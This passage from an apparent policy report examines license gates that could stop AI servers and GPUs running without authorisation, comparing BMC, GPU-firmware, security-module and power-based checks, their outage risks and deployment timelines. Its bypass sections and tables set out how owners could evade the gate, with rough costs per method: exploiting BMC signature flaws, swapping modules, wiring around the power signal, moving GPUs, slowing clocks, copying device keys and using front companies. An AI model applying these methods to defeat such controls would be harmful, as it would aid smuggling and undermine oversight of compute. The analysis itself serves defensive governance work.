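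Certificate issuers sometimes leave the business. eMudhra (2026), an Indian company, announced on 22 October that it was leaving the global market for website certificates. The decision followed the compromise of secret keys behind eight of its issuing authorities, according to an InfoWorld article excerpted in Slashdot's *As eMudhra Exits Cert Business, Users Face New PKI Trust Decisions* (2026). eMudhra is offering customers free replacements from another issuer, Sectigo, and has promised to keep its status services running until the last certificate expires or is replaced.

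That kind of exit works because browsers already trust many issuers, but a BMC with a single authority's key in its firmware has no other issuer to switch to. BMCs are also embedded devices, and an analyst in the same article warns that appliances and embedded devices keep their own lists of trusted issuers and don't update them on the same schedule as browsers.

A server can become locked out while in storage, even if every company involved stays in business. Some of the certificates that Windows uses to recognize Microsoft's update servers expire in May and June 2027, and *Prepare for Windows Update certificate rotation in 2027* says that some versions of Windows will need manual attention from administrators before then. Likewise, a spare AI server that spent two years in a warehouse might miss a change of authority key and reject every new license. Someone would first have to update its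 BMC, which is possible on standby power as long as the manufacturer still offers the update.

The authority could plan for its own closure by putting a successor's public key in the BMC from the start, or by leaving a permanent license for each server with a trustee. Permanent licenses would end enforcement on those servers, which might be acceptable for ten-year-old hardware but not for the current generation.

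### What the safeguards cost

The failures at Microsoft and Amazon suggest that a 24-hour license is too short. An authority outage as long as O2's would have left only 18 minutes of the 23-hour allowance to clear the backlog. A 30-day license is longer than any of these technical faults required. For sites with a network connection, seven-day licenses with hourly check-ins look like a better compromise. They would survive an outage of almost seven days and, within seven days, stop an owner who was refused renewal. They would not cover an authority that closed for weeks in a budget dispute, and isolated sites would still need longer licenses.

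Other safeguards cost less in speed than a longer license, and some cost nothing.

| Safeguard | What it protects against | Cost in enforcement speed |
|---|---|---|
| Longer license or grace period | Any outage at the authority | A day for every day of extra tolerance |
| More frequent check-ins | Any outage at the authority | None |
| Several signing sites | Loss of one site | The time a refusal takes to reach every site |
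| Staggered expiry | Faulty licenses and rushes | None in the worst case |
| Staged rollout | Bad firmware or license formats | Weeks, if the update closes a loophole |
| Two authority keys with different expiry dates | A forgotten date | None, but there is a second key to guard |
| License saved through power cuts | A rush after a blackout | Up to one save interval per power cut |

With several signing sites, the others could keep issuing licenses if one burned down or lost its connection. Each site would need an up-to-date list of refused owners, because a refused owner could otherwise apply to a site whose list was out of date. Extra sites don't protect against a flaw they all share, and they can introduce new flaws. Amazon ran three independent copies, for safety, of the component behind its 2025 outage. The outage began when a slow copy overwrote a newer plan with an old one and another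 copy then deleted the old plan.

Staggering spreads renewals evenly across the week, so about 12 of the example cluster's servers would check in each hour. If the authority started signing faulty licenses, a few dozen servers might fail before someone noticed, instead of all 2,048. If the authority refused to renew an owner's licenses, that owner's servers would stop one by one instead of together, but none would run past V + G.

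A staged rollout might send new firmware to 1% of servers, then to 10% a week later and to the rest a week after that. The two-week delay does no harm for an ordinary update, but if the update closes a loophole that owners are using to avoid the license check, most servers keep the loophole for those two weeks.

As an equivalent of Google's off-switch, the authority could also keep a signed emergency license, valid for seven days on any server, and publish it if its own systems failed badly. Each BMC would record the license's number so that it could be used only once. This would get lawful operators running again within hours, as long as their BMCs could still check a license. It would also give another week to every owner who had been refused a license, and anyone who stole the file in advance could release it at any time.

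## How hard would it be for an owner to get around the gate?

A BMC is designed to let a server's owner control the machine remotely. A license gate would require it to sometimes refuse the owner's commands, but BMC makers have mostly worked on keeping outsiders out. O'Gara and colleagues see the same problem in AI chips, whose designers had other threats in mind. Using existing security parts to enforce rules on owners would make those parts much more tempting targets.

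In Petrie's later chip design, an attacker would have to defeat most of the thousands of license checks without damaging the circuits around them. A BMC gate has only one controller and one power-on signal, so an owner who gets past either can use all eight GPUs.

The most important question about any bypass is how much of the work the owner must repeat for each server. Petrie's goal is to prevent unauthorized use of 10,000 chips or more, and the example cluster has somewhat more than that, so an owner who bypasses the gate on only three servers gains very little.

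### Changing the controller's firmware

The cheapest bypass at scale is to change the BMC's firmware so that it skips the license check. Signed firmware is supposed to prevent this, but its record on BMCs is poor.

Nvidia's *Analyzing Baseboard Management Controllers to Secure Data Center Infrastructure* reports that the company's offensive security team found 18 vulnerabilities in a BMC firmware package commonly used in data centers. The team built nine working exploits, all without the source code. One flaw let an attacker run code on the BMC without logging in. The firmware lacked several protections that are standard on modern computers, and the team could also take over the host from the BMC. The firmware came from AMI, which supplies many server makers, so the flaws affected many products besides Nvidia's. AMI has since patched them.

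Outsiders also attack BMCs. In June 2025 CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, added a login flaw in AMI's BMC software to its catalog of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to exploit (CISA, 2025). Eclypsium, the security company that discovered the flaw, says in *A Historic First* that it was the first BMC flaw in the catalog.

An owner can already log in, so login flaws are of little use to them. Flaws in the signature check matter more, because they could let the owner run firmware that the manufacturer didn't sign. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-6198* (2025), a notice from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, records one on a Supermicro board called the X13SEM-F. Four months later, in January 2026, Supermicro's *Vulnerability Disclosure* announced two more signature-checking flaws across more than 100 models of board, including the X13SEM-F. Supermicro knew of no malicious use. Its severity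 score assumes that the attacker already has high-level privileges on the BMC, which normally makes a flaw less worrying, but an owner has those privileges from the day the server arrives.

Patches also help less than usual. CISA urges organizations to install them promptly, but an owner who wants to evade the gate would rather keep the flaw. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* explains that rollback protection blocks only firmware versions older than the minimum stored in the device. If the manufacturer once signed a flawed version, owners can keep exploiting it indefinitely on any machine whose minimum has not been raised above that version. The authority could refuse licenses to servers with old firmware, but this would put pressure only on owners who still want licenses.

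Attestation typically covers only the firmware that the BMC loaded at startup. If an administrator uses a flaw to change the program while it is running, the BMC may still produce a clean attestation.

Nobody has published a figure for the cost of developing a firmware bypass for a license gate, but a reasonable guess is about $1 million, enough for a few specialists working for several months. An administrator could then apply the bypass over the management network in minutes per server, and it would work on every server with the same board and firmware version. The best defenses are a root of trust that checks the BMC's firmware, rollback protection, and testing by people who don't work for the manufacturer. These would make a bypass more expensive to develop, though the Supermicro case suggests that a manufacturer can get the signature check wrong more than once.

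### Replacing the controller or going around it

An owner who can't change the BMC's firmware could replace the BMC itself, most easily on servers where it sits on a plug-in control module. Someone would first have to develop a module that runs the server properly without the gate. That is a serious firmware project, though a smaller one if the manufacturer already sells an ungated version. If each module then cost $500 and took half an hour to fit (both guesses), the example cluster would need about $1 million in parts and 1,024 hours of work, which ten technicians could finish in under three weeks. Where the BMC is soldered to the motherboard, the owner might have to replace the whole board, which would perhaps cost several thousand dollars and take a few hours per server.

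A replacement BMC would lack the device key registered with the authority, so it couldn't pass a check-in, and an inspector with a list of serial numbers would find it quickly. O'Gara and colleagues also suggest component pairing, in which parts compare identifiers and won't operate with a part they don't recognize. With pairing, the power-sequencing chip could accept commands only from the BMC installed at the factory. Most current boards would need new hardware for that, and a repair shop would need the authority's permission to replace a failed BMC.

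The owner could also leave the BMC alone and start the host by another route, such as the wire to the sequencer or, on some servers, the power button. An electronics engineer would have to study each model of board once. A technician might then need a few dollars of parts and an hour of work per server, or about a working year for the cluster. A working BMC would detect that the host was running without permission and could cut the power, so the owner would have to disable that response as well.

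Bypassing the gate with a wire leaves physical changes that an inspector can see, and the bypass can't spread over a network. A seal over the case would make the changes easier to spot. A stronger defense is to replace the plain voltage signal with a signed message that a root-of-trust chip must verify before it releases the processor from reset, because a wire can't be used to forge a signature.

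### Moving the GPUs to another server

The gate is part of the server, but nearly all the value is in the GPUs, which an owner could move into servers that have no gate. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* uses a price of $30,000 for an H100, and at that price the example cluster's GPUs are worth about $490 million. If a suitable server without GPUs cost $50,000, again a guess, moving all the GPUs would cost about $100 million, or a fifth of what they are worth. Each server might take two technicians half a day.

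That is the most expensive of the bypasses described so far and needs the least skill. The work has some precedent. O'Gara and colleagues cite reports from November 2023 of assembly lines that converted consumer graphics cards for use in AI data centers.

Newer machines make it harder to move GPUs into another server. Petrie and Aarne write that each compute tray in the GB200 system holds two units, each combining a CPU with two GPUs. An owner couldn't put those GPUs into an ordinary server and would probably replace the tray's control module instead.

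Moving the GPUs into new servers leaves plenty of evidence, including empty servers and a large order for servers without GPUs. But the GPUs will run normally in the new servers unless the GPUs themselves check for a license or for their original server.

### Deceiving the check

An owner could also leave the gate in place and feed it false information, for example by slowing the BMC's clock so that the last license takes longer to expire. Check-ins would normally expose the slow clock, but an owner who has been refused a license has no more check-ins to worry about. The defense in that case is a second clock that the owner can't reach.

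Lying about identity is more useful to an owner, and the simplest version involves no tampering. A front company buys servers, ships them to a forbidden customer and keeps applying for licenses as though they were still in its own building. The company passes on genuine requests from genuine BMCs and sends the licenses back, so the gate opens as designed. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* notes that smuggled chips would depend on false license applications, which give investigators something to check. One surprise visit to the registered address would expose the fraud. But the gate's effectiveness is still limited by how well the authority knows where the servers are.

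If the authority did check locations, a smuggler might try to copy a device's secret key and answer the checks from somewhere else. Tee and Happel warn in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* that someone with physical access can potentially extract keys stored on a chip. Extracting a key probably takes specialist equipment and days or weeks per device. A sealed key, which the chip will use only while it runs approved firmware, is harder to misuse by changing the software, but sealing does not rule out a physical attack. Tee and Happel propose identifying GPUs by small hardware differences instead, and in small tests they re-identified GPUs with up to 100% accuracy.

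### What each bypass would take

The costs and times here are rough estimates based on how the parts work.

| Bypass | Skill | Cost and time per server | Does one success spread? | Trace | Main defense |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change BMC firmware | A few specialists, then any administrator | Minutes, after about $1 million of development | Yes, to every server with the same board and firmware | Failed attestation, or possibly none | Signed firmware, rollback protection and outside testing |
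| Replace the BMC module | Firmware developers, then technicians | $500 and half an hour, plus development | The design does, but the fitting does not | Unregistered part | Component pairing and inspection |
| Power the host another way | One engineer per board model, then technicians | A few dollars and an hour | The method does, but the work does not | Altered wiring | Signed release signal, seals and inspection |
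| Move the GPUs | Technicians | $50,000 and half a day | No | Empty servers and unusual orders | A check in the GPU, and inspection |
| Slow the clock | Hardware engineer | Perhaps an hour or more | The method does, but the work does not | Mismatch at the next check-in | Second, protected clock |
| Lie about who has the server | None beyond paperwork | Very little | Yes, to whole shipments | Servers missing from their registered site | Location checks and surprise visits |
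| Copy a device key | Hardware security laboratory | Days or weeks, and possibly tens of thousands of dollars | No, if every device has its own key | Two devices with one identity | Sealed keys and hardware fingerprints |

Defenses against the methods in one row do little against those in the others. For example, even perfect firmware signing would leave the wiring open to tampering, and pairing the BMC with the board does not stop an owner from using a front company.

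Access to one controller can also give an owner access to another. GCVE (2025), a public vulnerability database, lists a flaw in Nvidia's GB200, GB300 and B300 systems that could let a BMC administrator gain administrator access to the HMC, the separate controller on the GPU board. A gate that relied on the HMC to identify or disable GPUs would have been vulnerable to any owner with the BMC password.

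### Owners who write their own firmware

Cloud companies that write and sign their own BMC firmware can leave out the license check without having to find a flaw, so a gate in that firmware works only if they agree to include it.

A gate is of some use if the owner consents to it. A company might agree to one as a condition of buying chips, or because the law requires it, and let auditors read the source code and confirm that the servers run that code. The gate would then guard against mistakes and rogue employees. It wouldn't physically prevent the company from bypassing it later, but the company would have to do so deliberately, and several engineers would know.

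The alternative is a separate locked chip, like the root-of-trust chips described earlier, that controls the reset line and runs firmware the company can't sign. The company could still change its fan control and power settings freely. CNAS (2024), a Washington research institute, also thinks operating licenses would work best with a dedicated security module, though it is describing a module for AI chips.

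But the company also designs the motherboard, so it could install the locked chip and still leave a second route to the reset line, perhaps as a maintenance feature. The authority would have to examine the board design and compare finished boards with it. Petrie recommends a similar process for AI chips, in which auditors would review the final design and take apart a sample of the manufactured chips. Boards are much easier to examine than chips because most of their wiring is large enough to trace with ordinary equipment.

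### From a careless firm to a state

A careless firm forgets a renewal, loses track of servers or sells them without telling anyone. It isn't trying to get around the gate and wouldn't spend money to do so. A basic gate with signed firmware would be enough for this kind of firm, and a BMC is a reasonable place to put it.

A smuggler with some engineers is harder to stop. Ansari divides attackers into commercial firms, well-resourced groups outside government, and states, and expects the second group to use physical attacks selectively. A smuggler would probably start with the front company, because it is cheap and needs no engineering. If the authority stopped issuing licenses, the smuggler could pay for a firmware bypass or a batch of replacement modules. One hundred smuggled servers contain about $24 million worth of GPUs, so the smuggler could afford a $1 million bypass, and the engineers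 could also sell it to other smugglers. Evidence of tampering would matter little to a smuggler in a country where no inspector will open the servers.

A large company has better engineers but much more to lose. Petrie and Aarne expect such a company to cheat only if it thinks it can avoid detection, and to involve few employees because any of them might talk. They cite the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which dozens of employees helped cars pass tests they should have failed, as an example of how large a deception can get. Replacing 2,048 control modules has no innocent explanation, so a company would prefer a bypass that does, such as old firmware that nobody got around to updating.

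Petrie and Aarne imagine a state putting hundreds of people on a secret effort, or thousands on an open one. Ansari argues that even a state would find it implausibly expensive to edit thousands of chips one at a time in a laboratory, and that a backdoor added during design or manufacture is the bigger danger. The point about expense doesn't apply to a BMC gate, because its weak points are firmware, a plug-in module and a wire, which ordinary technicians can tamper with in bulk without editing any chips. The concern about backdoors applies fully, because many server makers buy their BMC firmware from the same few suppliers, and one hidden flaw could affect a large share of the world's servers.

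Current BMCs are far from able to stop a state from getting around the gate. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) concludes that sealed hardware protecting an AI model's trained weights would have to exceed FIPS 140-3, the US security standard for cryptographic devices, to resist the most capable attackers. Protecting weights is harder than enforcing licenses in one respect, because a thief needs to break into only one device. Still, a BMC on a plug-in module with a removable cover is nowhere near FIPS 140-3.

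### Is it enough to raise the cost or leave evidence?

O'Gara and colleagues call a device tamper-proof if no relevant attacker has the means to tamper with it, and tamper-evident if an inspector can quickly and cheaply detect tampering. Ansari argues that AI hardware should aim to be tamper-evident. It has to make cheating more expensive than compliance for commercial firms and smugglers, and ensure that a state's attacks on its own chips leave traces others can find. The model is the International Atomic Energy Agency, which relies on accounting and inspections rather than on making uranium impossible to divert.

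The cost of getting around a BMC gate is a weak deterrent by itself. At an assumed rental price of $2 per GPU-hour, the example cluster produces about $790,000 worth of computing a day. A $1 million firmware bypass would pay for itself in less than a day and a half, and replacing every module would do so in about three days once the servers were running again. The gate would strongly deter an owner only if they also risked fines, prison or the loss of future chip supplies, and those penalties depend on someone detecting the tampering.

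Looking for evidence of tampering works better, because training a large model takes many servers and an owner can't hide changes to all of them. Suppose an owner has physically tampered with a tenth of the cluster's 2,048 servers, and inspectors can recognize the tampering. If they open 30 servers at random, they have about a 96% chance of finding at least one that was tampered with. If the owner has tampered with only 20 servers, or 160 GPUs, that chance falls to about 26%, and inspectors would need to open about 285 servers to raise it to 95%. Random inspection is therefore likely to catch large violations, which matter most, but will miss many small ones.

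These figures depend on tampering being visible. A firmware bypass might leave no mark on the hardware, and an owner with a day's notice of an inspection could reinstall the official firmware. Inspectors would need a record that the owner can't erase, such as a counter in the root-of-trust chip that goes up each time the BMC loads new firmware. Petrie and Aarne mention that people can apparently defeat some Cold War seal designs too, but doubt that anyone could do so across much of a data center unnoticed.

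Inspections could also come too late to prevent a violation. If inspectors come every six months, an owner could bypass the gate after one visit and finish a 90-day training run before the next. The inspectors would then have proof of the violation only after the owner had the trained model. The interval between visits would have to be shorter than the shortest training run that the authority wanted to prevent.

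Evidence also doesn't stop an owner who no longer cares who finds out. Petrie and Aarne accept this, and say that enforcing a treaty against a country that openly breaks it would take hardware that permanently disables itself when someone tampers with it. They still think an imperfect system can be useful, and cite the Biological Weapons Convention, where in their account surprise inspections made secret violations more difficult. The example is awkward because the Soviet Union ran a very large secret biological weapons program for years after joining.

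Self-disabling hardware exists on a small scale. Petrie and Aarne count four cryptographic devices on sale with the top physical-security rating under the FIPS 140 standard, none of them publicly broken, although researchers did break an older IBM model. A BMC uses little power, so a manufacturer could fairly easily seal it in a similar enclosure. But the owner could tamper with the power-on signal where it leaves the enclosure for the rest of the board. To protect the signal as well, the enclosure would have to contain the whole server, including eight GPUs that can each give off more than a kilowatt of heat. A false alarm might then destroy $240,000 worth of GPUs.

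Repairs are a problem for both kinds of protection. At the failure rates discussed earlier, technicians would open between one and four of the example cluster's servers a day to make legitimate repairs, and someone the authority trusted would have to watch each repair and reseal the server.

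## Would the check be better placed in the chip, a security module or the building's power?

An owner who wants to train a model needs the GPUs and can replace almost everything around them. A check inside the GPU is therefore harder to escape than one in the BMC. However, it depends on the chipmaker, and the strongest versions need chips that nobody has built. Cutting power to a rack or building needs no new chips or firmware, but it stops licensed and unlicensed servers alike.

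### GPU firmware

Moving the check from the BMC's firmware to the GPU's would defeat several bypasses. If the owner moved the GPUs to a server without a gate, the check would go with them. If the owner replaced the BMC or started the host with a jumper wire, the server would run, but its GPUs would still do no work. Petrie and Aarne add that signals inside a chip are harder to tamper with. The license could also cover one GPU at a time, which a BMC gate handles badly.

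Current GPUs already have somewhere to run the check. Nvidia reportedly puts 10 to 40 small management cores on each GPU, and some of them form a controller with access to the whole chip, including its memory.

The chipmaker would have to sign the new firmware and block older versions. It would also need a way to get the update onto GPUs whose owners don't want it, perhaps by making new driver software work only with the new firmware. An owner could stay on the old driver but would gradually lose support for new AI software. CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024) suggests starting with chips bound for places with a high risk of smuggling. The chipmaker could install the firmware on those before shipping them.

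Firmware in the GPU is still open to physical attack. Petrie and Aarne describe a common method in which the attacker loads altered firmware and disturbs the supply voltage just as the chip checks the signature, so that the check wrongly passes. On the 2,048-server example cluster, the attacker would have to do this to 16,384 GPUs, and probably again whenever one restarted. A flaw in the firmware's code would be a bigger problem, because one discovery could unlock every GPU of the same model, as with a BMC.

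Licensing each GPU separately would also create eight times as many licenses that could be wrongly refused. If each license had a 1 in 10,000 chance per month of wrongful refusal, the cluster would have about 1.6 wrongful stops a month, compared with 0.2 with one license per server. The 1.6 stops would still equal only about 1% of the 141 interruptions a month that a cluster of this size might expect anyway.

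### Thousands of off-switches in one chip

Petrie's embedded off-switches would replace the single firmware check with thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, spread across the chip. Each block does a simple but essential piece of the chip's work, but only while it has an unused allowance from a recent license. In Petrie's smallest example, a block routes data inside the chip, sending a packet left if its address starts with 0 and right if it starts with 1. Other blocks might handle additions. When a block's allowance runs out, it stops doing its piece of the work and the chip's computation goes wrong.

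Petrie's design aims to reverse the imbalance that security engineers usually complain about, in which a defender has to succeed every time and an attacker only once. Under this design, an attacker who gets past one block, or even a hundred, still has an unusable chip.

Each block is small. A compact circuit for checking signatures takes about 9,000 logic gates, or 36,000 transistors at four per gate, and one published random number generator needs about 70 transistors. Petrie therefore allows 40,000 transistors per block. Ten thousand blocks would use 400 million transistors, or 0.5% of the 80 billion in an H100.

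Ansari considers that budget tight once designers add glitch detectors and protection against attackers who read secrets from a circuit's power use or timing. The objection is reasonable but probably doesn't rule out the approach. Petrie's main design stores no secret in the block, so it needs less of that protection. Even if every block grew to 200,000 transistors, 10,000 blocks would take up 2.5% of the chip, which a chipmaker would notice but could accept.

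Communication is more awkward. Petrie estimates that each authorization requires the chip to send out about 10 kilobytes of challenges, the random numbers that the license has to match. At 16 bytes per challenge, that covers roughly 600 blocks, and 10,000 blocks would need 160 kilobytes. The whole cluster would send between 164 megabytes and 2.6 gigabytes per round of licenses. A network could handle this easily. But Petrie acknowledges that random numbers look just like encrypted data, so a security officer at an isolated site couldn't tell whether a drive full of challenges also held stolen files.

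The allowances also disappear whenever the chip loses power. A BMC can keep a license through a restart, but a GPU with these blocks would have to wait for the authority to issue new allowances after every power cycle.

Petrie recommends mixing several kinds of block, so that a break in one type of cryptography wouldn't unlock the chip. One kind uses no cryptography. The block and the authority share a 10,000-bit secret, and each license has to contain the 50 bits that the block requests. After 100 licenses, enough for about five years, the owner would have seen at most half of the secret. Forging another license would mean guessing about 25 bits, which could take a year at one guess per second.

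No chip with these blocks exists. Building one would take substantial work by a leading chip designer, and thousands of extra circuits could complicate the chip's layout. A mistake in these circuits could block lawful use. Petrie expects ordinary chip-testing methods to control that risk, but a fault in the circuits would be permanent, whereas a manufacturer can patch firmware.

Chip designers could also build in a way to slow the GPU. Ma, Forzani and colleagues simulated this on an Nvidia A100 running language models. Performance fell by up to 80% when they cut access to parts of the chip's memory system to an eighth of normal, and the chip settled at its new speed within 80,000 clock cycles, less than a tenth of a millisecond. They wanted to restrain a dangerous AI model without shutting down other work on the chip. An 80% cut would be a fairly mild penalty for an expired license, since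 an owner could make up the difference with five times as many GPUs.

### A guarantee processor and its security module

The 2025 proposal for flexible hardware-enabled guarantees uses one well-protected supervisor, called a guarantee processor, instead of thousands of small ones. It sits between the AI chip and the outside world and can inspect the data and instructions going in and out. A tamper-proof enclosure surrounds both chips and the memory. If someone breaks in, the enclosure erases the secret keys and can also destroy the AI chip.

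This arrangement allows much more selective licenses than a BMC could enforce. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* suggests requiring a license only for certain actions, such as a very large training run. It also proposes a baseline set of uses that remain available after a license lapses. These might include any work on a small cluster, or running an approved model with its safeguards in place. A hospital could then keep using AI to read scans during a licensing failure that stopped a training run in the same building.

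The baseline has to be hard to change, or the authority could take it away. But that also makes it hard to close loopholes or to remove an approved model that later turns out to be dangerous.

Petrie and Aarne consider several places for the guarantee processor, including the plug-in management module (DC-SCM). The module is easy to replace, and using it should require less cooperation from chipmakers than using other parts, because the GPUs' performance depends on it less. Nvidia's 72-GPU NVL72 racks use a nearly standard version, with the same electrical connections but 10% smaller. It may also be possible to let the module read the GPUs' memory directly.

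Their main objection is that it is easier to feed false readings to a part that sits off the main data path. For example, a request to read GPU memory has to pass through other components, any of which might return altered data. Nvidia's current confidential computing mode also blocks outside devices from reading GPU memory.

Petrie and Aarne prefer the network card, which carries the data between servers during a large training run. A replacement card would have direct access to that data, and Amazon already fits its own cards in NVL72 systems. But a check in the network card wouldn't stop a job that fits inside one server, or inside one rack whose GPUs have their own fast links.

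False readings matter less if the module only checks a license. But without an enclosure around the GPUs, the module would have little advantage over an ordinary BMC with good firmware protection, because the owner could still swap the module, wire around it or move the GPUs.

A full guarantee processor would also need far more computing power than a BMC, which has two cores of the kind found in old smartphones. Petrie and Aarne would like the processor to be able to recheck the work of one of the 192 processing units in a Blackwell GPU.

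CNAS proposes a simpler security module, built into every high-end AI chip, that would block the chip unless its license and firmware were both current. The firmware condition would stop owners from continuing to use an old, flawed release. The BMC could also require its own firmware to be current, but only until an owner exploited a flaw in that firmware.

### Cutting power to the rack or building

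At 10 kilowatts per server, the example cluster draws about 20 megawatts before cooling. An owner can't easily hide a supply that large or replace it quickly. Someone who controlled the building's main switch could stop all 16,384 GPUs in seconds, whatever firmware they were running.

The switch would also stop everything else in the building, including storage, other customers' work and the cooling. The BMCs would lose standby power, so they couldn't fetch new licenses. The switch wouldn't help against a few unlicensed servers either, because twenty of them would use 1% of the cluster's power, too little to stand out on the building's meter.

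Cutting power by rack is a little more precise. If the same GPUs were in NVL72 racks, there would be about 228 racks, and cutting power to one would stop 72 GPUs. That might suit an owner who had licensed racks as units, but it would also stop any training run that used that rack along with others.

Grid operators already plan to cut power to data centers for other reasons. According to ZURB's *the grid just told data centers it might pull the plug*, PJM Interconnection, which runs the grid from Virginia to Illinois, will disconnect data centers of 50 megawatts or more during shortages from June 2027. The example cluster would be below that threshold if it were alone on its site. PJM's rule is meant to save electricity, so a data center that switches to its own generators still complies. Under license enforcement, those generators would let the operator bypass the cutoff, so the authority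 would have to control them too.

Lowering the power limit is less drastic than cutting power. Nvidia has software that sets limits for GPUs, racks and larger groups across a site and can respond to emergency policies, but only on a best-effort basis. The data center's operator runs the software, so it is useful if the operator wants to comply, but an operator who doesn't could turn it off.

Monitoring a building's power may be more useful than controlling it. Ansari rates power monitoring as ready to use for detecting large computing sites, and infrared images can reveal the heat of undeclared ones. However, power readings alone can't distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as a climate simulation, and Ansari found no published study of how often power monitoring would raise false alarms. An authority could still compare a site's power use with its licenses. If a building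 were still drawing 20 megawatts after the authority had refused every server in it, the authority would have good reason to send an inspector.

### Pairing the GPU with the BMC

A BMC has a network connection and can count the days on standby power, but its gate doesn't follow the GPUs to another server. GPU firmware follows them but can't measure time while the GPU is off. A paired design would use both, with each GPU running only if the BMC presented a valid license. Nobody appears to have published such a design, but it could work like this:

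1. The BMC gets a license from the authority. The license contains the BMC's public key and the identities of the server's eight GPUs.
2. The BMC turns on main power. Each GPU starts in a locked state, in which it answers management requests but runs no jobs.
3. Each GPU sends the BMC a random number.
4. The BMC signs the number with its device key and returns it with the license.
5. The GPU checks the authority's signature, finds its own identity in the license and checks the BMC's signature. If everything matches, it unlocks for 24 hours.
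6. The GPU sends a new number before the 24 hours are up. Once the license expires, the BMC stops signing and the GPUs lock within a day.

Unlike a BMC gate alone, this makes the GPUs unusable in a server without a gate. A replacement BMC module wouldn't have the right key, so it couldn't unlock them. If an owner used a jumper wire to power on the host, its eight GPUs would still be locked. Crashing the BMC, which disables an ordinary runtime gate, would stop the GPUs within a day.

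Pairing the BMC with a check in GPU firmware makes licensing simpler than using the firmware check alone. The BMC can keep the license through a restart, and with weekly check-ins, the example cluster would send about 293 requests a day instead of 2,341.

The weak point is the expiry date, because the GPU relies on the BMC to determine when the license has expired. If a single firmware flaw let an owner change the BMC's behavior without losing access to its device key, the BMC could keep approving an expired license forever, defeating both halves of the design.

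To prevent this, the GPU would need its own limit. It could divide each license into one-day portions, measured in clock cycles, and burn a fuse at the start of each portion. If it burned the fuse at the end instead, an owner could restart the GPU just before then and use the same portion again. As with the BMC's license counter, daily portions would probably use more fuses than current chips have free. Weekly portions would need far fewer, but a lawful operator would lose up to a week of the license at every restart. The full version of pairing would therefore probably require new GPUs.

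Pairing also doesn't prove that the BMC and GPUs are in the same box. An owner could put the GPUs somewhere else and relay their random numbers to the original BMC over a network. This would get around a location rule, though the GPUs would still stop when the license expired.

The new faults mostly come from making the GPUs depend on the BMC, a small computer they could previously do without. If each BMC hung once every two years and the GPUs locked before anyone fixed it, the cluster would lose about 85 servers a month, increasing its interruptions by 60%. The 24-hour allowance is meant to prevent this by leaving time for the BMC to restart itself or for a technician to replace it. A one-hour allowance would enforce the license faster but leave far less time for repairs.

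Replacing the BMC also leaves eight working GPUs, worth about $240,000, idle until the authority issues a license for the new BMC, and the operator can't move them to a spare server in the meantime. The authority could allow any GPU in the cluster to work with any of the cluster's BMCs, which would require a list of about 262 kilobytes at 16 bytes per GPU. That would make repairs easier but let the owner rearrange licensed GPUs freely.

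Finally, the GPU maker and the server maker would have to keep their firmware compatible. A bad update from either could lock every GPU that received it. On Nvidia's boards, the messages would also have to pass through the HMC, the GPU board's own controller.

The BMC's main advantage is that a server maker can add a license gate there without the chipmaker's help. Pairing the BMC with the GPU gives that up. If the chipmaker is willing to help, the check belongs in the GPU, with the BMC supplying the time and relaying messages. Otherwise, a BMC gate is the most a server maker can offer.

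### How soon could any of this work?

Ansari rates governance mechanisms as currently deployable, near-term, requiring research and development, or speculative. Off-switches in the chip are rated as requiring research and development. Remote disablement gets the same rating technically, but Ansari calls it politically speculative because countries that import chips would object to someone else being able to turn them off. Ansari doesn't rate a BMC gate, which would probably count as near-term because it needs engineering but no new science.

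Petrie and Aarne's estimate of 3.7 to 7.9 years for checks built into the chip combines 1 to 4 years to change the leading chip designs with 2.7 to 3.9 years after launch for older chips to stop mattering at the frontier. The wait after launch would be longer if companies added new chips more slowly. At the growth rate Petrie and Aarne cite, 2.3 times a year, the chips in use at launch would make up about 11% of Nvidia's total computing power after 2.7 years and 4% after 3.9.

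CNAS estimates that leading firms would need 18 months to 4 years of work on its security module. Ansari adds 4 years for the hardware to spread, a figure from the same CNAS research, for a total of 5.5 to 8 years. The two estimates roughly agree, but they aren't independent because Onni Aarne helped write both. If a chipmaker started in December 2026, Petrie and Aarne's range would give an end date between mid-2030 and late 2034.

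Add-on hardware could arrive sooner. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that one version of the guarantee processor could be ready to add to existing chips after less than two years of design and testing, not counting the time to manufacture and install it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* also describes devices outside the chip as the best way to adapt existing hardware, and warns that insecure AI chips may need replacing if the check must run inside them. But the strongest external devices would need redesigned hardware next to the chip.

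In the table, the times for the BMC gate, the paired design and power control are guesses, because nobody has published estimates for them.

| Where the check is | What it stops | Resistance to the owner | Outage risk | Works on deployed machines? | Time to deploy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BMC firmware | One server | Low | One server per mistake, or all of them after a bad update | Yes, if the owner installs the update | Months to a year |
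| GPU firmware | One GPU | Medium; the check moves with the GPU | Eight times as many licenses to manage | Yes, with the chipmaker's signature | About six months for Petrie's 2024 design, plus installation |
| GPU paired with BMC | One server's GPUs | Medium; higher if the GPU keeps its own count | A BMC failure can stop working GPUs | A basic version might | One to two years |
| Add-on guarantee processor | Chosen kinds of work | Medium to high, depending on the enclosure | Lower if basic uses stay available | Yes, with new parts | Under two years to design and test, plus installation |
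| Embedded off-switches | One GPU | High | A hardware flaw would be permanent | No | 3.7 to 7.9 years |
| Rack power | Up to 72 GPUs in an NVL72 rack | Medium; rewiring is visible | Stops licensed work in the rack | Yes | Months |
| Building power | The whole site | High if the authority also controls the generators | Stops everything, including cooling | Yes | Weeks to months, once the authority has legal power |

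## Who would hold the keys, and would governments and buyers accept it?

Whoever controls the license authority's signing key can decide which AI servers run. The main chip-security bill in the US Congress wouldn't grant that power, although one of its sponsors wants to propose operating licenses in 2027. Chipmakers and the Chinese government have already objected to the possibility of a remote off-switch.

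### How a boot lock became a location check

Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat in the House of Representatives, is a former particle physicist who has designed computer chips. Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling to China with new bill* (2025) describes two rules Foster wanted regulators to write. One would require tracking AI chips after export, and the other would require preventing chips from booting unless they were properly licensed under export controls.

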